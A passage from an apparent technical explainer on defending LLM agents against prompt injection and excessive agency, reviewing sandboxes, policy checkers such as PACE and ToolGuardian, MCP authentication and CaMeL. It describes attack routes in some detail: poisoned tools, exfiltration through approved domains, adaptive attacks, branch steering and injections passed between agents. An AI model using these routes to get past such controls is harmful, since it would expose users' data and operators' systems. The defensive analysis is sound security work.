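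OWASP's guidance on excessive agency recommends giving an agent's database account only the permissions the agent needs. For example, an agent that suggests purchases may need to read a table of products. It should have no access to other tables and no right to add, change or delete records.

Limits on columns are not enough for the customer assistant, because all customers' orders are in the same table. Row-level security adds a condition that the database applies to every query:

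```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT TO customers
  USING (customer_login = current_user);

CREATE POLICY all_orders ON orders FOR SELECT TO reporting_agent
  USING (true);
```

Here each customer has a database account in the group `customers`. If the assistant logs in with the current customer's account and asks for every order in the table, PostgreSQL returns only that customer's 12 orders and gives no sign that the other 9,988 exist. The reporting agent needs its own policy because, once row-level security is on, an account without a policy gets no rows. If someone forgets to add a policy, users will complain about missing rows, but no data will leak.

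Shops usually use one shared database account for all customers rather than a separate account for each. The handler records the current customer's identity in a session setting, which the policy reads. This works for queries a programmer wrote, but it does not suit `run_sql`. PostgreSQL lets a session change such settings, so the model's query could change the identity that the policy reads.

Row-level security does not apply to administrators, accounts granted a special exemption or, by default, the table's owner. The account that created a table owns it, and many applications keep using that account for everything. An agent that uses it is not restricted by the developer's policies, however carefully they are written. In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant's account was also exempt.

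Database permissions also cannot limit how often an agent uses them or what it does with the data afterwards. An account that is allowed to cancel one order can usually cancel them all, and an agent that was allowed to read 12 delivery addresses can put them in an email. The handler should also stop any query that runs too long, because a session can change its own time limit.

### What a sandbox leaves open

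Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run shell commands in a sandbox that, according to Anthropic's announcement of the feature, has two main limits. A command can read and write files in the current project folder, but cannot change files outside it. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox. The proxy restricts which domains the command may contact and asks the user about new ones.

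The operating system enforces the file limit when a program tries to open a file, so it doesn't matter how the model wrote the command or which program it used. Lists of forbidden commands fail because they depend on those details. On Linux, according to Anthropic's setup guide, a program called bubblewrap isolates the files and another, socat, relays network traffic to the proxy. An optional filter blocks Unix domain sockets, which are channels between programs on the same computer. The guide includes a test that tries to create a file in the user's home directory. If it succeeds and the user has not permitted writing there, the sandbox may be off or missing a component.

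Suppose the shop's agent runs its script for finding lost parcels in this sandbox, with the parcels folder as its project and the courier's domain approved. If a prompt injection leads the agent to add a line that sends the files to an unknown site, the proxy will stop the connection or ask the user. If the added line deletes the parcel files, the sandbox will allow it, because the script has write access to that folder. The script could also send customers' details to any account or page on the courier's site, because the approval covers the whole domain. This may be a leak if other people can read what the script uploads.

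Anthropic's documentation warns that an isolated agent with network access can still leak data it can read, and that one with a writable project folder can still change the project's code. As Anthropic describes it, the default file limit covers changes to files outside that folder, not reads, so a user who keeps passwords or access keys elsewhere on the computer should also block access to those paths.

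The sandbox also has a narrow scope, since it restricts only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in file tools, its MCP servers and its hooks (commands that it runs automatically at set moments) run directly on the computer, so an MCP server with a path traversal flaw remains as dangerous as before. Anthropic documents ways to put the whole Claude Code process inside the boundary, such as running it in a container or a virtual machine. These protect the computer better, but they do not protect remote systems. Even if the container has no flaws, an agent with a valid login for the shop's web host and permission to contact it can still delete the shop's website.

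### Progent and rules about tool calls

A policy check sits between the model's call and the handler. It can use information that an operating system lacks, such as the tool's name, the meaning of each argument and the user's request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes *Progent* (2025), an early system of this kind whose rules, written in a language based on JSON Schema, allow or forbid tools under stated conditions. The shop could allow `send_email` only when the recipient is the current customer. It could also choose what happens when Progent blocks a call, such as returning an error to the model.

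Writing such rules by hand is tedious and easy to get wrong, although Progent has tools that check them for type errors and overlapping conditions. A language model can also draft the rules from the user's request and the available tools, restricting each relevant tool to what the task needs. Some of those needs become clear only during the task. If a customer asks the assistant to email whoever handled an order, the address is unknown until the agent looks it up. Progent therefore has the model check after a tool call whether the result justifies changing the rules and, if so, write the new ones.

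This makes Progent more flexible, but it also means outside text can influence the rules. The check and the update use separate prompts, so an attacker would have to mislead the model twice. The protection still depends on a model recognising malicious instructions in a tool's output, which is the weakness that led people to want fixed rules. Handwritten rules that never change avoid this problem but block some legitimate tasks.

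### ToolGuardian

A rule that checks one call at a time can miss harm caused by a sequence of calls. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) presents a system that examines each tool before an agent may use it, then checks calls in the context of the task and earlier calls. Its rules use Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming in which a developer states facts and conditions, and a solver works out what follows from them. For example, a rule might deny any tool that both runs shell commands and uses the network. The same facts and rules always produce the same decision, and a reviewer can trace which rule caused it.

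The worked example has two harmless tools, one that queries a database and one that updates projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. An agent first reads some database records, which ToolGuardian allows because the task permits database access. The agent then tries to update a GitHub project. The task permits that too, and ToolGuardian would allow the update if it were the only call. But the update follows a read of sensitive data and would send something to an outside service, and no exception covers that combination, so ToolGuardian refuses the workflow.

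The paper's simplified rules base the refusal on the sequence of the two actions and don't check whether the GitHub update contains any of the records. An agent that looked up an order and then marked an unrelated task as finished would also be refused, unless someone had written an exception. This errs on the side of safety, but a company whose agents often move between internal data and outside services would need many exceptions, each of which reopens a route for data to leak.

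To test the examination of tools, Ravindran and Deochake used eight benign MCP tools and eight malicious ones, made by adding harmful behaviour to real open-source tools without changing their descriptions. They gave the rules progressively more evidence:

| Evidence about each tool | Malicious tools rejected, out of 8 | Benign tools rejected, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 5 |
| Description and system calls | 5 | 0 |
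| The above, plus effects observed in test runs | 6 | 0 |
| The above, plus source code | 7 | 2 |

Descriptions alone were useless for detecting malicious tools, because those tools had the same descriptions as the originals. Watching what the tools did helped a great deal. Reading their source code exposed one more malicious tool, but it also revealed powerful functions in legitimate ones. The rules rejected a benign terminal controller because it could run programs and capture the screen.

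The two zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look. With the evidence in that column, ToolGuardian restricted all eight benign tools, and it restricted or issued a warning for the malicious tools it failed to reject. It never admitted a benign tool unconditionally at any level of evidence. The paper does not measure how many tasks the restrictions would prevent.

Ravindran and Deochake tested decisions about calls during a task with 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several. ToolGuardian decided all 20 correctly. So did an ordinary program and a language model, gpt-oss-120b, when given the same facts and equivalent instructions. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the result mainly confirms that the rules work as intended. When they removed the ordinary program's rules about combinations of calls, it still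 decided all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but allowed four workflows that it should have refused. With less explicit instructions, the language model's accuracy fell to 75%. The paper gives no attack success rate because the tests compared decisions on prepared scenarios and did not involve attacks on a working agent.

### PACE

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind against attacks. PACE makes its decision immediately before a tool runs, when the actual arguments are available. The paper explains why using a mail skill, a package of code and written instructions that an agent can reuse. The code always calls `send_email(body)`, and the instructions tell the model what to write in the body. A harmless version tells it to use a fixed template, while a malicious version tells it to copy a credential into the message. Both versions have the same code and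 interface, so inspecting those before installation cannot distinguish them.

PACE checks each call in two ways. First, it compares the call's effects with what the user authorized. At the start, PACE turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects, with limits such as which resources the agent may touch and how much it may spend. Model output and tool results cannot extend this list. Second, PACE records where each argument came from and looks for any path from untrusted text or protected data to an effect that could do harm.

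Suppose the user has asked the agent to send the message. If the body contains only the fixed template, PACE permits the call because the effect is within the user's authority and no protected data is sent. If the body contains a credential that the operator has registered as secret, the confidentiality check fails and PACE blocks the call. The check can also recognise the credential in several common encodings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased or translated, and that short secrets can match innocent text by chance.

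The researchers tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. One benchmark, AgentDojo, gives agents ordinary office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. The first figure in each cell below is the success rate of the most effective of three types of attack, and the second is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed:

| Model | No defence | Progent | PACE |
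|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 3.0% / 57.8% | 0.0% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 61.5% / 64.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100% / 73.8% | 69.0% / 62.9% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

PACE prevented most attacks with little downside. Progent did well with Qwen but much worse with the other two models. However, Li and colleagues, who developed PACE, ran Progent themselves for this comparison, and results for any rule-based defence depend on who writes the rules. They also wrote PACE's policies and tool descriptions separately for each benchmark, though they stopped changing them before the final runs. An operator would have to do similar work for every tool an agent uses.

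The tests also show that newer models can still be vulnerable to tool poisoning. On MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark of malicious tool descriptions, the most effective type of attack succeeded against an undefended gpt-5.6-luna in 86.9% of cases. PACE reduced this to 2.7%, and the model's refusal rate barely changed. Across all eight benchmarks, PACE had or tied for the lowest attack success rate in 76 of the 79 comparisons counted.

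Li and colleagues report that PACE never reduced the share of completed tasks by more than three percentage points on a full benchmark. On a set of 60 tasks from one benchmark, AgentDyn, it halved Qwen's completion rate, from 66.7% to 33.3%, though they note that the mix of tasks was different. Because the reduction varies so much, it is hard to predict for a new use, and an operator should measure it on the agent's real work.

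Checking the user's authority provided most of the protection. With only that check on, Qwen completed 64.6% of a set of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 76.8% without any defence, and no attack succeeded. With only the check on the origin of data, no attack succeeded either, but Qwen completed just 13.6% of the tasks. Agents constantly use text from outside, so a rule that treats all of it as dangerous blocks nearly everything. The tested version of PACE therefore lets the authority check overrule the origin check. The paper's strongest mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version that never allows this, which the researchers did not benchmark.

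Fixed attacks can make a defence look better than it is, so Li and colleagues also tried attacks that adapted. Another copy of the model rewrote the planted instructions using information about what PACE had blocked, with up to 50 attempts per case. The attacker succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without a defence and in none against PACE. With so small a sample, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

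All 30 cases involved goals outside the user's authority, which should be the easiest for PACE to stop. The researchers found that the authorisation check would refuse the attacker's goal in 375 (60%) of AgentDojo's 629 combinations of task and attack. In the other 254, the user's request had already authorised that kind of action. Such goals were most common in tasks that used the chat program Slack (66 of 105) and in banking (84 of 144), which the adaptive test left out. PACE's other checks may stop some of these attacks. But if a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the system must check that the payee is correct as well as that the payment is allowed.

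PACE also depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. If a tool makes a request to another service that its description omits, as the inconsistent tools described earlier might, PACE cannot check that request.

### Who may call an MCP server

Permissions, sandboxes and policies all depend on the server being able to identify the caller. The first version of the Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, left this entirely to developers. Dhamsania (2026) lists the changes since then in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*. In March 2025 the protocol adopted OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets an application act for a user with a limited token instead of the user's password. A revision three months later required the application to specify which server each token is for. The November 2025 and July 2026 revisions changed how applications identify themselves,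 and the July revision also added a check on which login service has answered.

*Authorization* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, still makes authorisation optional. A server that supports it must verify that each token was meant for that server, and must not accept or pass on any other token. Suppose the shop's order server needs to ask the courier about a parcel. If it forwarded the customer's token, the courier could use it to read the customer's orders. The specification requires the order server to obtain separate credentials for the courier's service.

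Tokens can also have scopes, which state what the holder may do. The specification advises applications to request only the scopes they need. The customer assistant could start with permission only to read orders. If the customer then wanted to cancel one, the server would reject the call and name the missing scope, and the application could ask the customer to grant it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the protocol, adds that an application must use its credentials only with the login service that issued them. These rules cover servers reached over the web. A server on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from its environment.

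It is harder to establish how many servers follow the rules. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a scan of MCP servers on the public internet. Its most quoted result is that 380 of the 414 audited servers (91.8%) had an authentication weakness. In July, Padilla collected possible addresses from eleven sources, including code-sharing sites, lists of MCP servers and internet-wide scans, and confirmed 640 servers that completed the protocol's opening exchange. The full audit covered 414 of these. The others had gone offline, returned malformed replies or rejected every test request.

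This selection almost guarantees a high figure. Servers that demanded a login on first contact never entered the confirmed group, and Padilla writes that the testing covered only servers that required no authentication. The 91.8% therefore applies only to servers that were already open enough to test, not to all MCP servers. The 380 servers lacked OAuth, but some of them used fixed tokens or keys, which give some protection, though less than OAuth. The one scan that counted servers offering tools without any credentials found 106 out of 464, or 23%.

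The 640 servers advertised 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands, and Padilla says these tools required no login. Padilla identified them from their names and descriptions and did not run harmful commands, so some may be less powerful than they sound. A few servers may also account for many of the tools. Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand and reported them to the developers. One server could be made to contact an internal address that cloud providers use to supply credentials, the same kind of request forgery that Google and JPMorgan had to fix.

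Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. Many were probably experiments that someone put online and forgot. Padilla says the servers lack protection because the protocol's designers first had local servers in mind, where the operating system controls access, and because the tools for putting a server online do not turn on authentication by default.

Dhamsania reports that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency both recommend that organisations with many servers put a shared layer, or gateway, in front of them to check identity and permissions and keep records. One well-maintained gateway is easier to get right than dozens of separate login checks, but a mistake in it affects every server behind it.

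### Asking a person

A person can check whether a call does what the user wanted, which none of these controls can do. If the agent tries to cancel the wrong one of a customer's own orders, the database, the sandbox and the login check will all allow it, but the customer can spot the mistake at once. OWASP recommends requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Approval is most valuable for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money, publishing a document or deleting the only copy of a file.

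Frequent approval requests weaken this protection. Anthropic cites "approval fatigue" as one reason it added a sandbox to Claude Code, since people who repeatedly click "approve" may pay less attention to what they are approving. The sandbox lets routine commands run without asking, so users see fewer requests and have more reason to read each one. A shop could similarly let its assistant look up orders freely and ask the customer only before a cancellation or refund.

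The action that runs must also be the one the person approved. The approval request should show the real arguments, such as the order number, the items and the amount, and not only the model's summary of them. The orchestrator should keep those arguments fixed until the handler has run. If the amount or the order changes before then, the approval no longer applies and the orchestrator should ask again. PACE protects its automatic approvals in this way by freezing a call's arguments before checking them and cancelling the call if the relevant records or rules change before the tool runs.

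## Keeping untrusted text away from tools that act

Database permissions, sandboxes and policy checks all deal with a call that the model has already written. A designer can also control what the model reads before it writes the call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. One way to follow this rule is to have one agent read the untrusted text and a different agent take the actions.

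### An email task with two agents

Suppose a customer emails the example shop to ask where an order is. Because the email may contain a prompt injection, the shop splits the work between two agents. One agent, the reader, receives the email and has a single tool, which stores a short message for the other agent, the actor. The actor can look up orders and send email, but it never receives the customer's text.

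For this email, the reader's message might be:

```json
{ "request": "delivery_status", "order_number": 1042 }
```

The orchestrator accepts only three values for the request (delivery status, cancellation or other) and a whole number for the order. The actor looks up the order, and the mail handler sends the answer to the address on file for that order.

If the email contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the reader may try to follow it. But the reader cannot send email, and its message has no field that could hold the instruction. The reader can only report the wrong request or the wrong order. If it reports the wrong order number, the status goes to the customer who placed that order, which is confusing but reveals nothing to the attacker. A false cancellation would be more serious, so the shop should ask the customer to confirm any cancellation.

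Some tasks need the customer's own words, such as passing a complaint on to the courier. For these, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the dual LLM pattern, which they credit to a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison. The orchestrator stores the complaint under a variable name, and the actor writes a call that sends the variable to the courier. The orchestrator fills in the text only when the call runs, so the actor's model never reads it. The courier still receives the text, so an instruction planted in it could mislead the courier's staff or an agent that handles their mail.

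### The OpenClaw experiment

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, March 2026) tested this kind of split. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge whose participants wrote emails designed to make an assistant send unauthorised messages. From the 461,640 submissions, Cheng and Tsao kept those that had succeeded in the challenge's first phase and removed duplicates, which left 22,899. They ran these against a single OpenClaw agent using gpt-5-mini. 649 (2.83%) succeeded, and they used those to compare three defences.

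In the first setup, a single agent still read the emails and could send mail, but it had to write its summary as JSON, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. In the second, a reader agent without the mail tool wrote an ordinary summary for an actor agent that had the tool. The third used both the two agents and the JSON format.

| System | Successes among the 649 selected attacks | Rate on the selected attacks | Rate on all 22,899 attacks |
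|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no added defence | 649 | 100%, by selection | 2.83%, measured |
| One agent, JSON summary | 92 | 14.18% | 0.40%, estimated |
| Two agents | 2 | 0.31% | 0.009%, estimated |
| Two agents, JSON summary | 0 | 0% | 0%, estimated |

The two columns of rates cover different sets of attacks. With JSON formatting alone, 14.18% of the 649 attacks that had succeeded against the undefended agent still succeeded. This figure is not comparable with the undefended agent's 2.83%, which covers the full pool. Cheng and Tsao scaled the rates to the full pool to get the lower estimates in the last column, assuming without testing that none of the other 22,250 attacks would succeed against a defended agent. A model's output also varies between runs, so some of the 649 might have failed against the undefended agent on a second attempt, which would make all three defences look slightly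 better than they are.

Splitting the agent clearly accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. Two attacks succeeded with the split alone and none with JSON added, a difference too small to show that JSON helped. JSON alone was weakest against attempts to make the agent send out confidential budget figures, and 49 of those 173 attacks succeeded.

The split was also incomplete, despite the result of zero. In the combined system, content from 63.7% of the injections still reached the reader's summaries. A simple check looked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common attack phrases, but it only recorded matches and let every summary through. The actor received those summaries and could send mail, so the result depended partly on its model not acting on the injected content. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive the summary, and they do not report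 how well the agents did their legitimate work.

### Instructions inside structured messages

JSON marks where each field begins and ends, so a parser can separate the fields, but a language model receives the whole message, including the field contents, as a sequence of tokens. If the field for action items accepts any string, it can contain a request to send an email to a given address. The message would still fit the schema, and the request would look much like a genuine one from a customer.

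The shop's two-field message is safer because it has no free text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model examines each file and may answer only yes or no. A malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but it cannot pass an instruction to the agent that sends the email.

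Structured tool results may still make an injection less persuasive. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark of 87 tasks in 28 simulated workplaces, where an attacker can plant text in records that an agent will later read. Attacks succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free-form text than when they returned the same kind of content as JSON or YAML.

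Mou and colleagues suggest that free-form text lacks clear boundaries, which makes a model more likely to treat planted content as an instruction. They did not test this hypothesis separately. In ToolHazard, ordinary software formatted the tool results, whereas in OpenClaw, a model that had read the attack wrote the JSON summaries. Developers can adopt structured results with little effort, but the planted text still reaches a model that can call tools.

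Attacks were also more effective when the agent encountered them early in a task, and when they were in the last text field of a result. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by reordering the fields, but an attacker who can write to several fields could get around this.

### Deciding on the calls before reading

Another way to limit the influence of outside text is the "plan-then-execute" design, in which the model chooses its tool calls before it reads that text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The model first writes a plan with two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. The orchestrator then allows only those calls. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan already contains the calls and the address, but it can still change what the email says.

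The protection depends on how much of each call the plan specifies in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that plans two commands, one to find files and one to move them. If the model fills in the details later, an injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. A plan that includes an open-ended shell command restricts almost nothing, so declarative tools suit this design better.

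The plan can also be a complete program. For the shop manager's question about undelivered orders, the model could write the SQL query and a script to analyse the results, and the orchestrator could run both without showing the rows to any model. An instruction planted in a delivery note then couldn't influence a model, because none would read it. But the model also couldn't notice that the results include cancelled orders and correct the query.

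For most email and calendar work, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect fixed plans to reduce an assistant's usefulness only slightly, because the assistant rarely needs outside text to choose its actions. But the plan must be flexible enough to handle requests such as notifying all of someone's regular collaborators, where the assistant has to look up who they are and how many there are.

### How CaMeL tracks the origin of data

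CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines a fixed program with a record of where each value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, CaMeL's planning model receives the user's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A second, quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools.

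Suppose an employee of the shop asks the assistant to tell Anna the status of the order she mentions in her latest email. In simplified form, the planner might write:

```python
email = get_latest_email(sender="anna@example.com")
number = ask_quarantined_model("Which order number?", email, int)
order = look_up_order(number)
send_email(to="anna@example.com", body=order.status)
```

The planner writes all four lines before the email is opened. The quarantined model then finds the order number, and the interpreter stores it in `number` without showing it to the planner. An injection in the email therefore cannot add a call. According to the formal analysis of such agents in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), it can only make an answer wrong, which the plan then uses.

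A wrong answer can still do damage. If Anna's email names another customer's order, the program will look up that order and try to send her its status. CaMeL tags every value with its source and who may read it, so the tag on `order.status` would show that it belongs to the other customer. Just before `send_email` runs, CaMeL applies a policy that blocks the call because Anna isn't a permitted reader. If Anna asks about her own order, the same call goes through.

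A sandbox that permits email would permit both messages, whereas CaMeL's check depends on where the data came from, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains. The check cannot work if the order database does not record who may read each status. PACE, described earlier, also tracks the origin of arguments, but unlike CaMeL it does not require the agent to write its whole program in advance.

### CaMeL's results, then and now

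In its original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and adds that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The loss of seven percentage points looked small for a defence that did not depend on recognising attacks.

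Later tests have found larger drops in task completion. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times with each of two newer models. CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5 when its policy checks were off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on. Sixteen tasks give only a rough estimate, but the drop is large, and it comes from the policy checks that protect data rather than from the fixed plan.

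In the same set of runs, five attacks succeeded in the 622 runs completed with the checks off, and none succeeded in the 588 completed with them on. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a call that a sensible plan for the task would never include, so the plan alone should have been enough to stop the attack.

In two of the five successful attacks, the plan itself made the attack possible. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a program that looked up each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. This again let the file's contents determine which tools ran.

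*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on 112 tasks in which a main agent delegates work to specialised ones. Using CaMeL in every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no data policies, so these losses came from planning in advance, and policies could add to them. Stronger models seem to write better plans, but a loss of 13 points is still substantial.

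CaMeL makes more work for whoever describes the tools. An ordinary agent can call a tool and then look at the format of the result, but CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle the result before the tool runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of every tool's output.

They also measured attacks in a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers caution that the attacks were fixed and stronger ones might succeed.

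Narisetty and colleagues raise the same concern about this whole group of defences. Earlier defences, which tried to make models recognise or ignore injections, also did well against fixed attacks. When other researchers designed attacks specifically for twelve of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. A fixed program is probably harder to defeat than a detector, because rewording an injection cannot add a line to the program. As of June, however, nobody had run a standard, independent test of CaMeL and similar defences against attacks designed for them.

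An attacker could also look for errors in the tracking. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information that a program reveals by leaving something unchanged. If a program changes a variable only when a customer's balance is below a certain amount, an unchanged variable also reveals something about the balance. CaMeL tags the variable only if it changes, so a later check may treat an unchanged variable as public.

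### When one agent instructs another

The attacks that still succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests all crossed from one agent to another. In their demonstration, a user asked for a colleague to be sent a Slack message summarising job applicants. The main agent got the records from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary into a written request to a notification agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, and it remained in the summary.

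The main agent had treated the summary as untrusted data, but the notification agent received it as part of its user's request, which CaMeL trusts. The notification agent's planner therefore wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules. An agent that serves as a tool for another agent is an executable interface, even if its schema has only one text field, because it carries out instructions in the text.

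The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and data. The interpreter rejects the instruction if it depends on any tool's output. The receiving planner can refer to the data by name but cannot read it. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average in the delegation tests.

### Tasks that do not fit a fixed plan

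Most of the failures in those tests happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. An ordinary agent can add the step, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its plan. In other cases, a specialised agent could not find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for something similar. The main program did not check for this and used the wrong data.

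*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require an agent to adjust its plan. For instance, a checkout page might require the agent to log in first, or a site might send a one-time code by email. GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a defence. With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o, completed any. No attack succeeded either, but attackers have little to exploit when an agent completes no tasks.

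Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing this kind of adjustment, which helps explain why CaMeL did so well there. Neither benchmark represents agents' work in general. A company whose agent sends routine replies would probably lose less of the agent's usefulness than the AgentDyn result suggests, while one whose agent shops on unfamiliar websites could lose nearly all of it.

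Planners can prepare for some surprises by writing more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner tries to anticipate what might appear, such as a cookie notice, and writes a branch for each possibility. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agents retained up to 57% of leading models' performance.

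More branches also give an attacker more to choose from. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, which led the agent to click on it and visit the attacker's site. The attack added no new action, because the planner had already written a branch for closing cookie notices. Policies are hard to apply here because the same click call might close a notice or confirm a purchase, depending on what is under the pointer.

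*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that controls where data can go without fixing the agent's plan in advance. The agent writes short programs in Scala, and a compiler checks each one before it runs. Confidential data arrives in a wrapper, and the compiler rejects any program that could pass the contents to a file, a website or the agent's own conversation without permission. The agent can read ordinary results before writing its next program, so it can adapt. Untrusted text can still influence that program, but cannot give it access to anything the operator has withheld.

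All these designs have the most difficulty with tasks in which the user wants outside text to determine the action. If the shop's owner asks an agent to pay a supplier's bill, the amount and account number have to come from the bill. A strict policy blocks payments based on untrusted data, so the bill goes unpaid. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can approve the use of particular data in advance. It completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the attacker had replaced the contents of a file that the user had told the agent to pay from. The agent made the kind of payment the user requested, and the record of the account number's source was correct. To catch the fraud, the shop would need to check the bill against something else, such as a list of its suppliers' account numbers.
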